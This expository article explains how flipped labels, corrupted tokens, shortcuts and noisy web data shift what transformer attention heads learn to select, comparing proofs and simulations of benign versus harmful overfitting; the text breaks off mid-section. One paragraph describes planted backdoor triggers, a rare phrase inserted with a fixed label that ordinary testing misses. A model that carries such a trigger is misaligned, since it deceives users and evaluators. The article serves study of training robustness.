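# How corrupted or mislabelled training data alters what attention layers learn to select

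## Attention as a learned choice of what to read, and the ways training data can be wrong

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many image classifiers. Its characteristic part, the attention layer, lets the computation at one position of an input draw on information from other positions. The network learns which positions matter during training, which adjusts its numbers until its outputs agree with the training data, so errors in the data can lead it to select the wrong positions. A sentiment classifier trained on wrongly labelled film reviews might learn to ignore the word "dreadful" in some of them and rely on the reviewer's name instead. Researchers have studied this through proofs about very small models, synthetic tasks, full-size models trained on deliberately damaged data, and inspection of finished models. Their answers do not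 entirely agree, partly because "bad data" covers several different faults.

### What an attention head computes

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in an image classifier, small square patches). The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head is a unit that multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to get three more vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. For the position that is doing the reading, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token within reach. The results are the attention scores $a_1, \dots, a_T$. A function called softmax then turns them into attention weights:

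$$s_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_u e^{a_u}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. The value vectors hold the information the head reads, and the queries and keys determine how much it reads from each token. A head's selection rule is the learned pattern that determines which tokens get high weight.

In the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layer applies the same small network to each position separately, so it can transform what attention has gathered but cannot read from other tokens. Training can also fit a wrong label by changing the feed-forward weights, without having to change attention's selection rule.

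### How a label moves attention

Theorists usually cut this machinery down to a single head that classifies its input as $+1$ or $-1$. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, also freeze the value part, so that each token contributes one fixed number $\gamma_t$, its token score. The output is

$$f = \sum_t s_t \gamma_t$$

and its sign is the predicted class. The token score is what the output would be if the head read that token and nothing else. (It is easy to confuse with the attention score $a_t$, which only controls how much weight the token gets.)

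Suppose training raises $a_t$ slightly. Softmax then lifts $s_t$ at the rate $s_t(1-s_t)$ and lowers every other weight $s_u$ at the rate $s_u s_t$, since the total has to stay at one. Adding up the effects on the output gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t} = s_t(1-s_t)\gamma_t - \sum_{u \neq t} s_u s_t \gamma_u = s_t(\gamma_t - f)$$

More attention to a token therefore raises the output if the token's score is above the current average $f$, and lowers it if the score is below.

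The label enters through the loss, a number that training tries to make small. With label $Y = \pm 1$ the usual choice is $\log(1 + e^{-Yf})$. Gradient descent changes each quantity a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If it could act on the attention scores directly, one step of size $\alpha$ would change them by

$$\Delta a_t = \alpha \cdot \frac{Y}{1+e^{Yf}} \cdot s_t(\gamma_t - f)$$

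Everything here except $Y$ and $\gamma_t - f$ is positive. Flip the label and every token that was gaining attention starts to lose it.

Take a positive review with three tokens that matter for the example: "superb" with score 1, "slow" with score −0.1 and "Tuesday" with score 0. The weights start equal, so $f = (1 - 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.3$. With a step size of 1:

| Token | Token score | Gradient $s_t(\gamma_t - f)$ | Change in attention score, correct label | Change in attention score, flipped label |
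|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 0.233 | +0.099 | −0.134 |
| slow | −0.1 | −0.133 | −0.057 | +0.077 |
| Tuesday | 0 | −0.100 | −0.043 | +0.057 |

Training on the correct label increases attention to "superb", while training on the flipped label reduces it. The flipped label also produces a gradient about a third larger, because the current prediction is further from that label and the loss is steeper there.

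At first, both "slow" and "Tuesday" gain attention under the flipped label. Once "superb" has lost enough weight for the output to drop below zero, "Tuesday" is above the average and begins to lose attention too. If training continues on this one example, nearly all the weight ends up on "slow" and the output approaches −0.1, which is barely enough to match the wrong label.

Because the gradient includes the factor $s_t$, a token with almost no attention weight gets almost no gradient, so a head that has stopped reading "superb" is slow to come back to it. The gradient also approaches zero when one token holds nearly all the weight, because $f$ is then close to that token's score. How much an example influences training thus depends on where the head currently reads. Sakamoto and Sato point out that even rare wrong labels can dominate the updates at some points in training, if the head has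 already settled on the correctly labelled examples.

A real attention head computes all its scores with the same matrices, so training on one example can change the scores in others. If a mislabelled review changes the attention score of "superb", the score changes in every review that contains the word, and training on the correctly labelled ones counteracts the change. If a reviewer's name occurs only once, no other review containing it can counteract a change in its score. "Superb" is a signal token, which carries information about the true label in new inputs as well as in the training data, while the name is a noise token, which carries no such information but can still identify one training example.

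In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) define a token's score as the label times the token's value. Flipping the label therefore reverses the ranking of the tokens, and the token that was worst becomes the "optimal" one. They proved that, from a suitable starting point, gradient descent drives such an attention head towards selecting one token per input, at least a locally optimal one. This result is a large part of why it makes sense to describe attention as selecting tokens and not just averaging them.

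*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula for a less simplified head, with vector outputs and learned values. The dot product of a token's value vector with the error signal at the reading position replaces the token score, and attention moves away from tokens where that product is above average. Training also moves each value vector against the error signals of the positions that read it, in proportion to the attention weight. So a token that gets slightly more attention becomes more useful to the position reading it, and then gets even more attention. A noise token that happens to help with a wrong label could gain attention through the same loop, which a model with frozen values leaves out.

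### Fitting every label, harmlessly or not

An example is clean if its label is correct, even if its input contains misleading tokens, and mislabelled if its label is wrong. The flip rate $\eta$ is the share of training examples that are mislabelled. If $\eta$ is 0.1, a model that learns only the true pattern agrees with 90% of its training labels. A model that agrees with all of them has overfitted, because it also reproduces the wrong labels.

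A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, has overfit benignly if it still predicts well on new inputs and harmfully if it predicts badly. An attention head can in principle overfit benignly by reading the signal token in clean examples and noise tokens in mislabelled ones. A new input contains none of the memorised noise tokens, so the head reads the signal token. Measured accuracy also depends on which test labels are used. If about 10% of them are wrong, as in the training data, even a model that always predicts the true label scores only about 90%.

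Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) use this setup in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, with one signal token per input and random noise vectors for the rest. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of a noise vector. In their theorems on flipped labels, the SNR largely determines which kind of overfitting occurs.

### Five kinds of bad data

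The formula describes flipped labels most directly. The input is intact but the label is wrong, so the loss on that example falls when the head selects tokens whose scores point to the wrong class. Those may be mildly misleading words such as "slow", or noise tokens whose scores happen to point to that class. Labels can also be wrong in ways other than a flip between two classes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which fine-tuned three existing language models, added label noise to a translation task by replacing the reference translation with an unrelated sentence.

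Damaged inputs have correct labels but corrupted tokens. The same experiments changed single characters in about 10% of the input words, or introduced grammatical errors such as "a apple". Because the label is still correct, training moves attention towards the readable tokens with the most evidence for the true class. If a typing error makes "superb" unrecognisable, its token score shrinks and the model does better if the head attends to "loved" three words later. This could even help the model learn, and typing and grammar errors did sometimes improve results slightly, while wrong labels did the most harm. But if the damage is so heavy that no informative token is left, training with a correct label rewards memorising noise tokens just as training with a wrong one does.

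This division between labels and inputs is clean only for classifiers. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, so every token serves first as a target and then as context. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated these roles by putting the same corrupted tokens only in the targets, only in the context, or in both. Random replacement tokens did more damage than plausible wrong words as targets, but less as context. The number of wrong tokens in a corpus is therefore not enough to determine how much harm they do, or whether they do it as targets or as context.

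Web data usually mixes good and poor text, with prose beside boilerplate and formatting debris. No particular label in this mixture is wrong, but a model learns to attend to whatever helps it predict each kind of text, so it learns selection rules for the poor text as well as useful ones for the good text. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, imitated such a mixture mainly by replacing some training sequences with random tokens. They suspected that models learn to process corrupted tokens by attending to earlier corrupted tokens, and they found that a short warm-up on structured synthetic sequences caused this pattern to weaken during later training. Attending to earlier random tokens may lower the loss by helping the model recognize that the sequence is random and spread its guesses evenly.

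A shortcut is a feature that agrees with the label in most training examples but does not determine it. Shortcuts can exist even when every label is correct. Selecting the shortcut lowers the training loss as long as the agreement holds, so the loss does not reveal the mistake. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a marker token appears twice and the model must repeat whatever followed its first appearance. The paper calls the marker a trigger, but it is an ordinary part of the task and was not planted to do harm. The intended solution is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

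In the training sequences, however, the number of filler tokens before the first marker always equals the number between the marked pair and the second marker. With three fillers in each gap, the markers are at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5, in the middle. A head that always reads the middle token gets every training example right. With one filler in the first gap and five in the second, the answer moves to position 3 and the middle token is filler.

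Both rules put their weight on the same token in every training sequence, so the gradient on the attention scores is the same for both. They differ only in how the queries and keys produce those scores. Shortcuts are therefore harder to spot than wrong labels, because someone who checked only which tokens the head selected during training would find nothing wrong.

A planted trigger is a misleading feature that an adversary adds on purpose. The adversary inserts a rare phrase into a small part of the training data and gives every input that contains it the same chosen label. On those inputs, an attention head that selects the phrase over everything else lowers the training loss. Clean examples do not counteract this because they do not contain the phrase, so accuracy on ordinary inputs can stay high and an ordinary test does not reveal the trigger. Only inspecting real models can establish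 how far their heads follow this pattern.

### Why a high attention weight is not an explanation

The formula for $f$ shows why attention weights are not a reliable list of reasons for an output. If the weights in the film review are 0.08 on "superb", 0.02 on "slow" and 0.90 on "Tuesday", the output is 0.078. All of the positive part comes from "superb", and "Tuesday" adds zero despite having nine tenths of the attention.

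Large models do something very similar. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in 98% of heads in widely used language models, the first token frequently gets the highest attention weight, although it carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the value vectors that these weights multiply in five open models, and found that the first token's vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than a normal token's.

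The direction of a value vector matters as well as its length, because vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) measure a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. They tested the measure on four language models by deleting the value vectors of supposedly important tokens and recording how much the predictions worsened. Of the four measures they compared, raw attention weight was the worst at identifying important tokens. They also dispute that sinks are passive, since a sink's value vector tends to oppose the others and dampen the output. Even the harmless "Tuesday" has a similar effect, cutting the output from 0.3 to 0.078 by taking up attention weight.

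Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before these measurements were made. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined a negative film review in which a trained model attended strongly to "waste". They constructed different weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged. Their main experiments used recurrent networks, which combine information from neighbouring words before attention is applied, so the vector at "was" may already have contained information from much of the sentence. With a simpler encoder that does not combine words, attention agreed considerably better with other measures of importance.

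Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that on some of the datasets, frozen attention weights perform as well as learned ones. If a task hardly needs attention, being able to scramble the weights with little effect is no evidence against them as explanations. This seems right, but it limits the original argument more than it supports the use of attention maps as explanations. Transformers also mix tokens at each layer, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes how this makes it hard to trace a prediction from weights in deep layers back to particular input tokens.

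A change in attention weights after training on bad data shows that a head selects differently. Showing that the model's output depends on this difference requires an intervention such as ablation, which means switching off a component of a trained model, for example a head, to see what depends on it.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a prediction hasn't changed because the attention weights haven't. If training changes the token score of "superb" from 1 to −1 and leaves the three weights equal, the output moves from 0.3 to about −0.37 and the predicted class flips. Something similar may have happened in the fine-tuning experiments with flipped labels, where accuracy fell but the ranking of tokens by attention weight barely changed.

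## Proofs about one attention head trained on flipped labels

The token selection theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues already covers wrong labels, but only for a fixed set of training examples, so it does not establish how the trained head behaves on new inputs.

In the paper's model, a token's attention score is the dot product of its key with a single learned vector $p$. For any choice of one token per training input, the max-margin vector is the shortest $p$ that puts each chosen token's attention score at least 1 above that of every other token in the same input. From a suitable starting point, $p$ grows without limit during training and its direction approaches that of a max-margin vector, so the attention weights approach 1 for the chosen tokens and 0 for the rest. If there is only one training input and all its tokens except the best have equal scores, gradient descent finds the best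 token from any starting point. With more inputs, it can get stuck on tokens that score higher than their closest competitors but are not the best.

Such a $p$ may separate the training tokens by the signal, which also appears in new inputs, or by accidental features of the noise tokens that new inputs lack. Two 2025 papers, one by Magen and colleagues (NeurIPS) and one by Sakamoto and Sato (ICML), worked out which happens when some labels are wrong. Their conclusions about weak signals seem to contradict each other.

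### The data

Both papers generate their data from a formula. Every input has $T$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers, and belongs to one of two classes. Each class has a fixed signal vector, and the two vectors are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$. One token per input carries the signal vector of the true class. Noise tokens consist of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. A randomly chosen fraction $\eta$ of the training examples get the wrong label.

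If the random numbers have variance 1, a noise token has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the SNR is $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large, any two noise tokens are almost perpendicular. With $d = 40{,}000$, their dot product is typically around 200, positive or negative, while the dot product of a noise token with itself is around 40,000. Training can therefore raise the attention score of one noise token and leave the others nearly unchanged, which is how a noise token can identify a single training example.

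Magen and colleagues use data in which the signal token is exactly the signal vector and the noise tokens are exactly perpendicular to it. Sakamoto and Sato add noise to the signal token too, and include weak tokens, each made of a small fraction $\rho$ of a signal vector plus noise. All the weak tokens point to the true class except one, the confusing token, which points to the other class, much as "slow" did in the positive film review. Sakamoto and Sato argue that confusing information makes annotation errors more likely, but their model flips labels at random, regardless of the tokens.

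### Two gradient steps

Magen and colleagues train both the vector $p$, which determines the attention scores $p \cdot x_t$, and an output vector $v$, which determines the token scores $\gamma_t = v \cdot x_t$. Both vectors start at zero.

In the first step only $v$ changes. Every token score is still zero, so shifting attention from one token to another would make no difference to the output, and $p$ gets no gradient. The output vector moves towards the tokens of examples labelled positive and away from the tokens of examples labelled negative. A signal vector occurs in about half of all examples, and most of their labels are correct, so its contributions add up. A noise token occurs only once. After a step of size $\beta$, the token scores in a training example have these sizes:

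$$|\gamma_{\text{signal}}| \approx \frac{\beta}{4T}(1-2\eta)\|\mu\|^2 \qquad |\gamma_{\text{noise}}| \approx \frac{\beta}{2Tn}\,d$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. The signal score has the sign of the true class, and the noise score has the sign of the training label. Their ratio is

$$\frac{|\gamma_{\text{signal}}|}{|\gamma_{\text{noise}}|} \approx \frac{1-2\eta}{2}\; n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$$

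The product $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ matters in every result below. A signal vector may be much shorter than a noise vector, but it appears in many training examples. The main condition in the theorems of Magen and colleagues is SNR = $\Omega(1/\sqrt{n})$, which means that the SNR is at least some constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, or equivalently that $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ stays above some constant.

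The paper's main simulation uses $n = 200$, $d = 40{,}000$, $\eta = 0.05$, $T = 2$, signal vectors of length 30 and a step size of 0.025, so the SNR is 0.15 and $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 4.5. The numbers below come from putting these values into the update equations, assuming that exactly 5% of each class is mislabelled and ignoring the small random overlaps between noise tokens. The scores and outputs are multiplied by the label (the true label for the new input), so a positive output agrees with that label.

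| | Clean example | Mislabelled example | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal token score after step 1 | 2.53 | −2.53 | 2.53 |
| Noise token score after step 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | about 0 |
| Output after step 1 | 1.89 | −0.64 | 1.27 |
| Attention weight on the signal token after step 2 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Output after step 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

After one step, the model predicts the true class of every example. Its training accuracy is 95% because these predictions don't match the wrong labels. The attention weights are still equal.

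Attention starts to change in the second step, when one mislabelled example has nearly 15 times as much influence on $p$ as one clean example. The loss is about five times steeper for mislabelled examples, because the model currently gets them wrong, and the gap between their two token scores is about three times as wide. Most of a mislabelled example's effect falls on its own noise token, because that vector is so long. The token's attention weight rises to 95%, which is enough to fit the wrong label.

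In each class, 95 clean examples raise the signal vector's attention score and 5 mislabelled ones lower it. Their contributions total 16.0 and 12.4 respectively, in the units of this calculation, so the signal token's attention weight in a new input rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

The prediction for the new input is still right, because its noise token is unrelated to anything in $v$ and has a score near zero. Benign overfitting in this model therefore doesn't require the head to select the signal strongly. The head only needs to put some weight on the signal token for the output vector to give the right prediction. The theorem's guarantees are similarly lopsided. For two tokens and the weakest signal it allows, it guarantees an attention weight of at least 97% on the noise token of a mislabelled example, but only about 2% on the signal token of a clean one. A remark in the paper raises the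 2% to 50% if the other constants may depend on the signal strength.

In the simulation, the head fitted all 200 training labels after two steps and still predicted well on 2,000 test examples. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, since it requires $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be at least 36 for two tokens, $d$ to be larger than $n^2/\eta^2$ (16 million here), and the step size to lie within a window only 2% wide. The simulation is evidence that these conditions are stricter than necessary. In another run, with 500 examples, the head overfitted benignly when $d$ was only twice $n$.

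The model also learned the signal before it memorised the wrong labels in runs without the exact two-step schedule. With a step size 250 times smaller, it classified the clean examples correctly after one step and fitted the wrong labels after about 150 steps. A stack of four attention layers needed roughly 20 steps, and the attention weights in its first layer followed the same pattern.

### When overfitting turns harmful

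Training normally runs for more than two steps, so Magen and colleagues also study a max-margin solution for the whole model. They limit the lengths of $v$ and $p$ and choose the pair that maximizes the smallest value of label times output in the training set. This roughly corresponds to long training with weight decay, a common technique that keeps the learned numbers small.

They prove that this solution overfits benignly if the SNR is at least some constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the SNR is below a smaller constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$ and each input has two tokens, the solution also fits every training label but misclassifies at least 1/16 of correctly labelled new inputs.

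A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose attention selects one token in each training example and the output has to be at least 1 in the direction of the label. Fitting an example through its noise token adds about $1/d$ to the squared length of $v$. Fitting a class through its signal vector adds $1/\|\mu\|^2$, however many examples the class has. The cost of memorising everything is therefore $n/d$, and the cost of using the signal for clean examples and noise tokens for mislabelled ones is $2/\|\mu\|^2 + \eta n/d$. Using the signal is cheaper if

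$$n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 > \frac{2}{1-\eta}$$

At a flip rate of 0.1, this is about 2.2. Magen and colleagues ran gradient descent at that flip rate across many sample sizes and signal strengths, with five tokens per input, and found that the boundary between good and bad test accuracy followed $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = 2.1$. The close agreement is probably partly chance, since the calculation is for the max-margin solution, which gradient descent does not have to reach.

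The calculation also suggests that the signal's strength and the number of examples affect the harm more than wrong labels do, although wrong labels make a weak signal somewhat weaker. The threshold would be 2 with no wrong labels and 3.3 with 40% of them. Below the threshold, memorising each example is easier than learning the signal, even when the label is correct. The proof of the lower bound treats clean and mislabelled examples alike for much the same reason, and it works for any constant flip rate below one half.

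The figure of 1/16 is a lower bound on the error rate, and actual rates may be much higher. In the proof, the noise token of a new input gets a high attention score at least a quarter of the time. In nearly half of those cases its token score has the wrong sign, because $v$ contains no information about that token. That would give an error of about 1/8, which the proof halves to cover the remaining terms.

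### Training only the attention

Sakamoto and Sato keep the output vector $v$ fixed and train only $p$ and the matrix that turns tokens into keys, because a trained output vector can memorise noise tokens by itself, which makes it hard to tell what attention contributes. Their fixed vector points roughly from the negative signal vector to the positive one. They show that a small first gradient step on the average loss over the data distribution would produce such a vector. This setup also resembles some parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, such as prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input tokens and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

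With this output vector, and after scaling, the signal token of a positive example has a score of about 1, its confusing token about $-\rho$ and its noise tokens about 0. Only a token with a negative score can fit a wrong label on such an example, so the confusing token makes fitting it possible. In Magen and colleagues' data, every noise token would score exactly zero under the same vector, so no selection of tokens could fit a wrong label.

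Sakamoto and Sato distinguish three regimes. If $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is very large, training reaches a point where the head classifies the clean examples and new inputs correctly but does not fit the mislabelled examples. The head attends to the signal token in the mislabelled examples too, because the many clean examples raise the signal's attention score faster than one mislabelled example can counteract with its own noise. One advantage over benign overfitting is that anyone could find the wrong labels by looking at the training errors.

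If $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is very small but $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of order $d^{-1/4}$, training reaches a point where the head fits every label, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs correctly. This result appears to contradict the lower bound of Magen and colleagues.

For $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ far below $d^{-1/2}$, Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting because random overlaps between noise tokens then affect the attention scores more than the signal does. They state this in a remark without proof. Neither the theorem nor the remark covers the range between $d^{-1/2}$ and $d^{-1/4}$, which for $d = 10{,}000$ runs from 0.01 to 0.1.

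The head fits a wrong label in two stages. The signal token has by far the worst score for that label, so it first loses attention relative to all other tokens. The confusing token then pulls ahead of the noise tokens. This second stage takes longer because the confusing token's advantage over them is only $\rho$, and with $\rho = 0.1$ its attention score rises about ten times more slowly. Attention in the film review with the flipped label shifted in the same order.

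### How a few wrong labels can dominate an update

A short calculation shows how 5% of wrong labels can outweigh 95% of correct ones. Write $s$ for the attention weight of the signal token, $\gamma$ for its score and $\bar\gamma$ for the average score of the other tokens under their share of the attention. The gradient on the signal's attention score was $s(\gamma - f)$, and since $f = s\gamma + (1-s)\bar\gamma$, it equals

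$$s(1-s)(\gamma - \bar\gamma)$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest at $s = 0.5$. Suppose 5% of the examples are mislabelled, and the head already gives the signal token a weight of 0.99 in clean examples but only 0.5 in mislabelled ones. The clean examples then contribute $0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0094$ to the update, and the mislabelled ones contribute $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0125$ in the opposite direction. The mislabelled contribution is larger, so the net update reduces attention to the signal token.

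This calculation assumes that the loss is equally steep for all examples. That is roughly true for Sakamoto and Sato, who keep the outputs small. If the outputs could grow, the loss would be steeper for examples the model still gets wrong, which would favour the mislabelled ones further.

This effect is limited because, at a flip rate of 5%, the mislabelled examples dominate only if $s$ is above about 0.987 in the clean ones. If $s$ fell back to 0.98, the clean examples would contribute 0.0186 and outweigh the mislabelled ones again. The mislabelled examples also lose influence as their own $s$ approaches 0. So the head's attention to the signal probably stops increasing rather than disappearing altogether.

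The direction in which the signal moves can change during training here, which seriously complicates the proof. In the linear classifiers studied in earlier work on benign overfitting, the share of wrong labels largely determines that direction. For the attention head, Sakamoto and Sato had to bound the attention weights of every example from above and below at every step, and deriving these bounds takes up most of the paper's appendix.

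### Why good predictions can come late

The same factor explains why the head may fit all the training labels long before it predicts well on new inputs.

For a clean training example, the gap is the attention score of its signal token minus that of another token. As the gap grows, $s(1-s)$ shrinks exponentially, so the gap eventually grows only with the logarithm of the training time. Each further increase of 1 in the gap then multiplies the total training time required by about 2.7.

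The gap comes from the signal vector, which all examples of the class share, and from the memorised noise of this particular example, including the noise within its signal token. When $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small, the signal's share of the gap is roughly $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$. This small share doesn't matter for the training example, where both parts help, but a new input lacks the memorised noise, so only the signal's share remains.

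With $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = 0.1$, the gap on training examples has to reach 10 for the signal to contribute 1. Since the gap grows logarithmically, this takes a training time proportional to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In general the factor is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2}\right)$$

so at 0.05 it is already 485 million. The theorem leaves out constants, which means that these numbers show how steeply the delay grows and not how many steps a real run would take. The key lemma also bounds the growth of the signal from below. It establishes that so much training is enough, and the claim that less would not do rests on a less formal argument.

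Researchers call this kind of delayed generalisation grokking. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) attributes most of the delay in transformers to the feed-forward layer, which memorises the training data and so suppresses the gradient that attention needs to concentrate on the informative positions. Sakamoto and Sato's model has no feed-forward layer. Its delay comes from attention alone, because the softmax saturates on the training examples while the signal is still weak. Both effects could be present in a full transformer. With either one, a model that has fitted noisy labels and predicts badly may not have finished learning, although a factor like $e^{20}$ would make it impractical to train the model until it did.

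This order is the reverse of the one Magen and colleagues observed, in which the model learned the signal in the first step and memorised the wrong labels afterwards. Their simulations of that order used fairly strong signals. The shared signal grows faster than any memorised noise when $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large, and more slowly when $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small.

### Three simulations compared with the theory

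Sakamoto and Sato simulated each regime with 20 training examples, 8 tokens per input, a flip rate of 0.2 and $\rho = 0.1$. They then repeated the runs with a full one-layer transformer, training every layer, including the feed-forward layer.

| Signal length | $d$ | SNR² | $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Training accuracy, attention only | Test accuracy, attention only | Training accuracy, full layer | Test accuracy, full layer |
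|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The run with the strongest signal fits the theory well. The attention-only model's training accuracy levels off at 0.8, exactly the share of correct labels, and the model makes no mistakes on new inputs.

The middle run overfitted benignly with $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = 4$, whereas the theorem guarantees benign overfitting when this quantity is much smaller than 1. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as $n$ and $d$ grow and does not specify a constant at which one regime gives way to the next. But the run provides little evidence about the surprising part of the theorem. At $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = 4$ the delay factor is $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.3, so there is hardly any delay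 to observe. The result is also consistent with the work of Magen and colleagues, since 4 is above their threshold of roughly 2.

The run with the weakest signal ended with a test accuracy of 0.87, which Sakamoto and Sato class as harmful overfitting. Its $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ of 0.1 would on its own suggest benign overfitting after a long delay, but their other condition explains the result, since the $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ of 0.005 is below $d^{-1/2}$ (0.014 here). In this run the head sometimes fitted a wrong label by selecting a noise token that happened to have a suitable score, whereas in the proof it selects the confusing token. Longer training might have improved the accuracy, but it also magnifies the random overlaps between noise tokens, so an improvement is far from certain.

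None of the three runs therefore shows benign overfitting well below the threshold of Magen and colleagues. Showing it under the theorem's conditions would require $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be above $d^{-1/4}$ and far below $1/n$, which is only possible if $d$ is far above $n^4$. For 20 examples that means well over 160,000 dimensions, and for 200 examples well over 1.6 billion. Further runs that varied the dimension and the signal length did support a boundary at a constant $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ between fitting the wrong labels and not fitting them.

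### Why the two papers seem to disagree

When the SNR is below the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, Magen and colleagues prove that overfitting is harmful, while Sakamoto and Sato prove that it can be benign. Both results can be correct because they concern different models, and the fixed output vector is probably the most important difference.

If $v$ is trainable and the signal is weak, the easiest way to fit a clean example is to build its noise token into $v$ and have attention select that token. Training then puts little pressure on either $v$ or $p$ to use the signal. If $v$ is fixed and already points along the signal, a noise token's score stays near zero whatever the head does, so the head can fit a clean example confidently only by attending to the signal token. Every clean example therefore moves attention slightly toward the right selection rule, even though memorised noise accounts for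 most of the gap.

The simulations with the full layer suggest the same thing. With the weakest signal, training everything lowered the test accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. This comparison also added a feed-forward layer and other parts, so it does not isolate the effect of the output vector, but it is the most direct evidence in the two papers.

Training time also affects whether overfitting appears harmful. Sakamoto and Sato's attention head does poorly on new inputs soon after it fits the labels and predicts well only after the exponential delay, so someone who stopped training early might report harmful overfitting. The lower bound of Magen and colleagues does not involve training time, because it concerns the best solution within given limits on the lengths of $v$ and $p$. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches this solution, but their experiments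 across sample sizes suggest that gradient descent behaves similarly.

The dimension requirements do little to resolve the conflict. The lower bound needs $d$ to be somewhat larger than $n^2$, and the benign result needs it to be far above $n^4$. Any dimension large enough for the second is also large enough for the first, so both theorems apply at some signal strengths. The requirements do show how narrow the benign regime is. In most cases where the signal is weak and the dimension moderate, only the harmful result has been proved, and only for two tokens per input.

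Magen and colleagues objected that an earlier version of Sakamoto and Sato's paper assumed that the attention weights behave in a particular way during training. The version published in 2025 starts from random weights and derives that behaviour. Sakamoto and Sato point out in turn that Magen and colleagues' two-step analysis does not follow the course of training, and that real tokens do not divide cleanly into pure signal and pure noise. Both criticisms seem fair, and Sakamoto and Sato's still applies.

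### What the assumptions leave out

The largest simplification is probably that noise tokens never recur. Real text draws on a limited vocabulary, so a word that helps the head memorise one mislabelled review will appear in others. If the head learns to select "Tuesday" because of one wrong label, it will also select "Tuesday" in correctly labelled reviews and in new ones. Memorising through attention should then be harder and more damaging than in the proofs, unless the model can identify an example by a rare combination of words.

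The wrong labels in both papers are also random, whereas annotators tend to make systematic mistakes, such as marking sarcastic reviews as positive. Tokens typical of sarcasm would then predict the wrong label in many examples. Such tokens would behave like a second signal in the proofs, which would shrink or remove the advantage the true signal gets from recurring. Both main theorems also require the flip rate to be below a small constant, so they give no guarantee for heavily corrupted data.

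Both proofs keep the number of tokens fixed while the number of examples grows, and they ignore word order. They use plain gradient descent on the full training set, whereas real training uses small random batches. The analysis seems easy to extend to more than two classes, and Sakamoto and Sato sketch how. They also trained the last attention layer of pretrained image and text models on noisy labels, but they could not control the SNR of the images.

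Both proofs also leave out the feed-forward layer, which can fit wrong labels. With the strongest signal, Sakamoto and Sato's attention-only model could not fit any of the mislabelled examples, while the full layer fitted all of them and still made no errors on new inputs. The full layer's training accuracy alone would not show whether attention or the feed-forward layer had memorised them, and proofs for two-layer models have to account for both.

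## Proofs for two-layer transformers, with wrong labels and with correct ones

The two-layer models in these proofs are simpler than a full transformer block. Their second layer is a single linear map, so they have no feed-forward layer that could memorise wrong labels. Unlike the models in the single-head theorems, they have a trained value matrix, and their queries come from the tokens instead of from one learned vector. With these additions, one can prove that a head can learn to attend to noise even when every training label is correct.

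### Correct labels and a weak signal

In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) study a simplified image classifier whose tokens represent image patches. One of the $T$ tokens is the signal vector of the true class. The others are random noise vectors, perpendicular to the signal vectors of both classes. One noise vector is $5\sqrt{T}$ times as long as the other noise vectors, or 20 times as long when there are 16 tokens.

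Every token takes a turn at reading, and the model averages the results:

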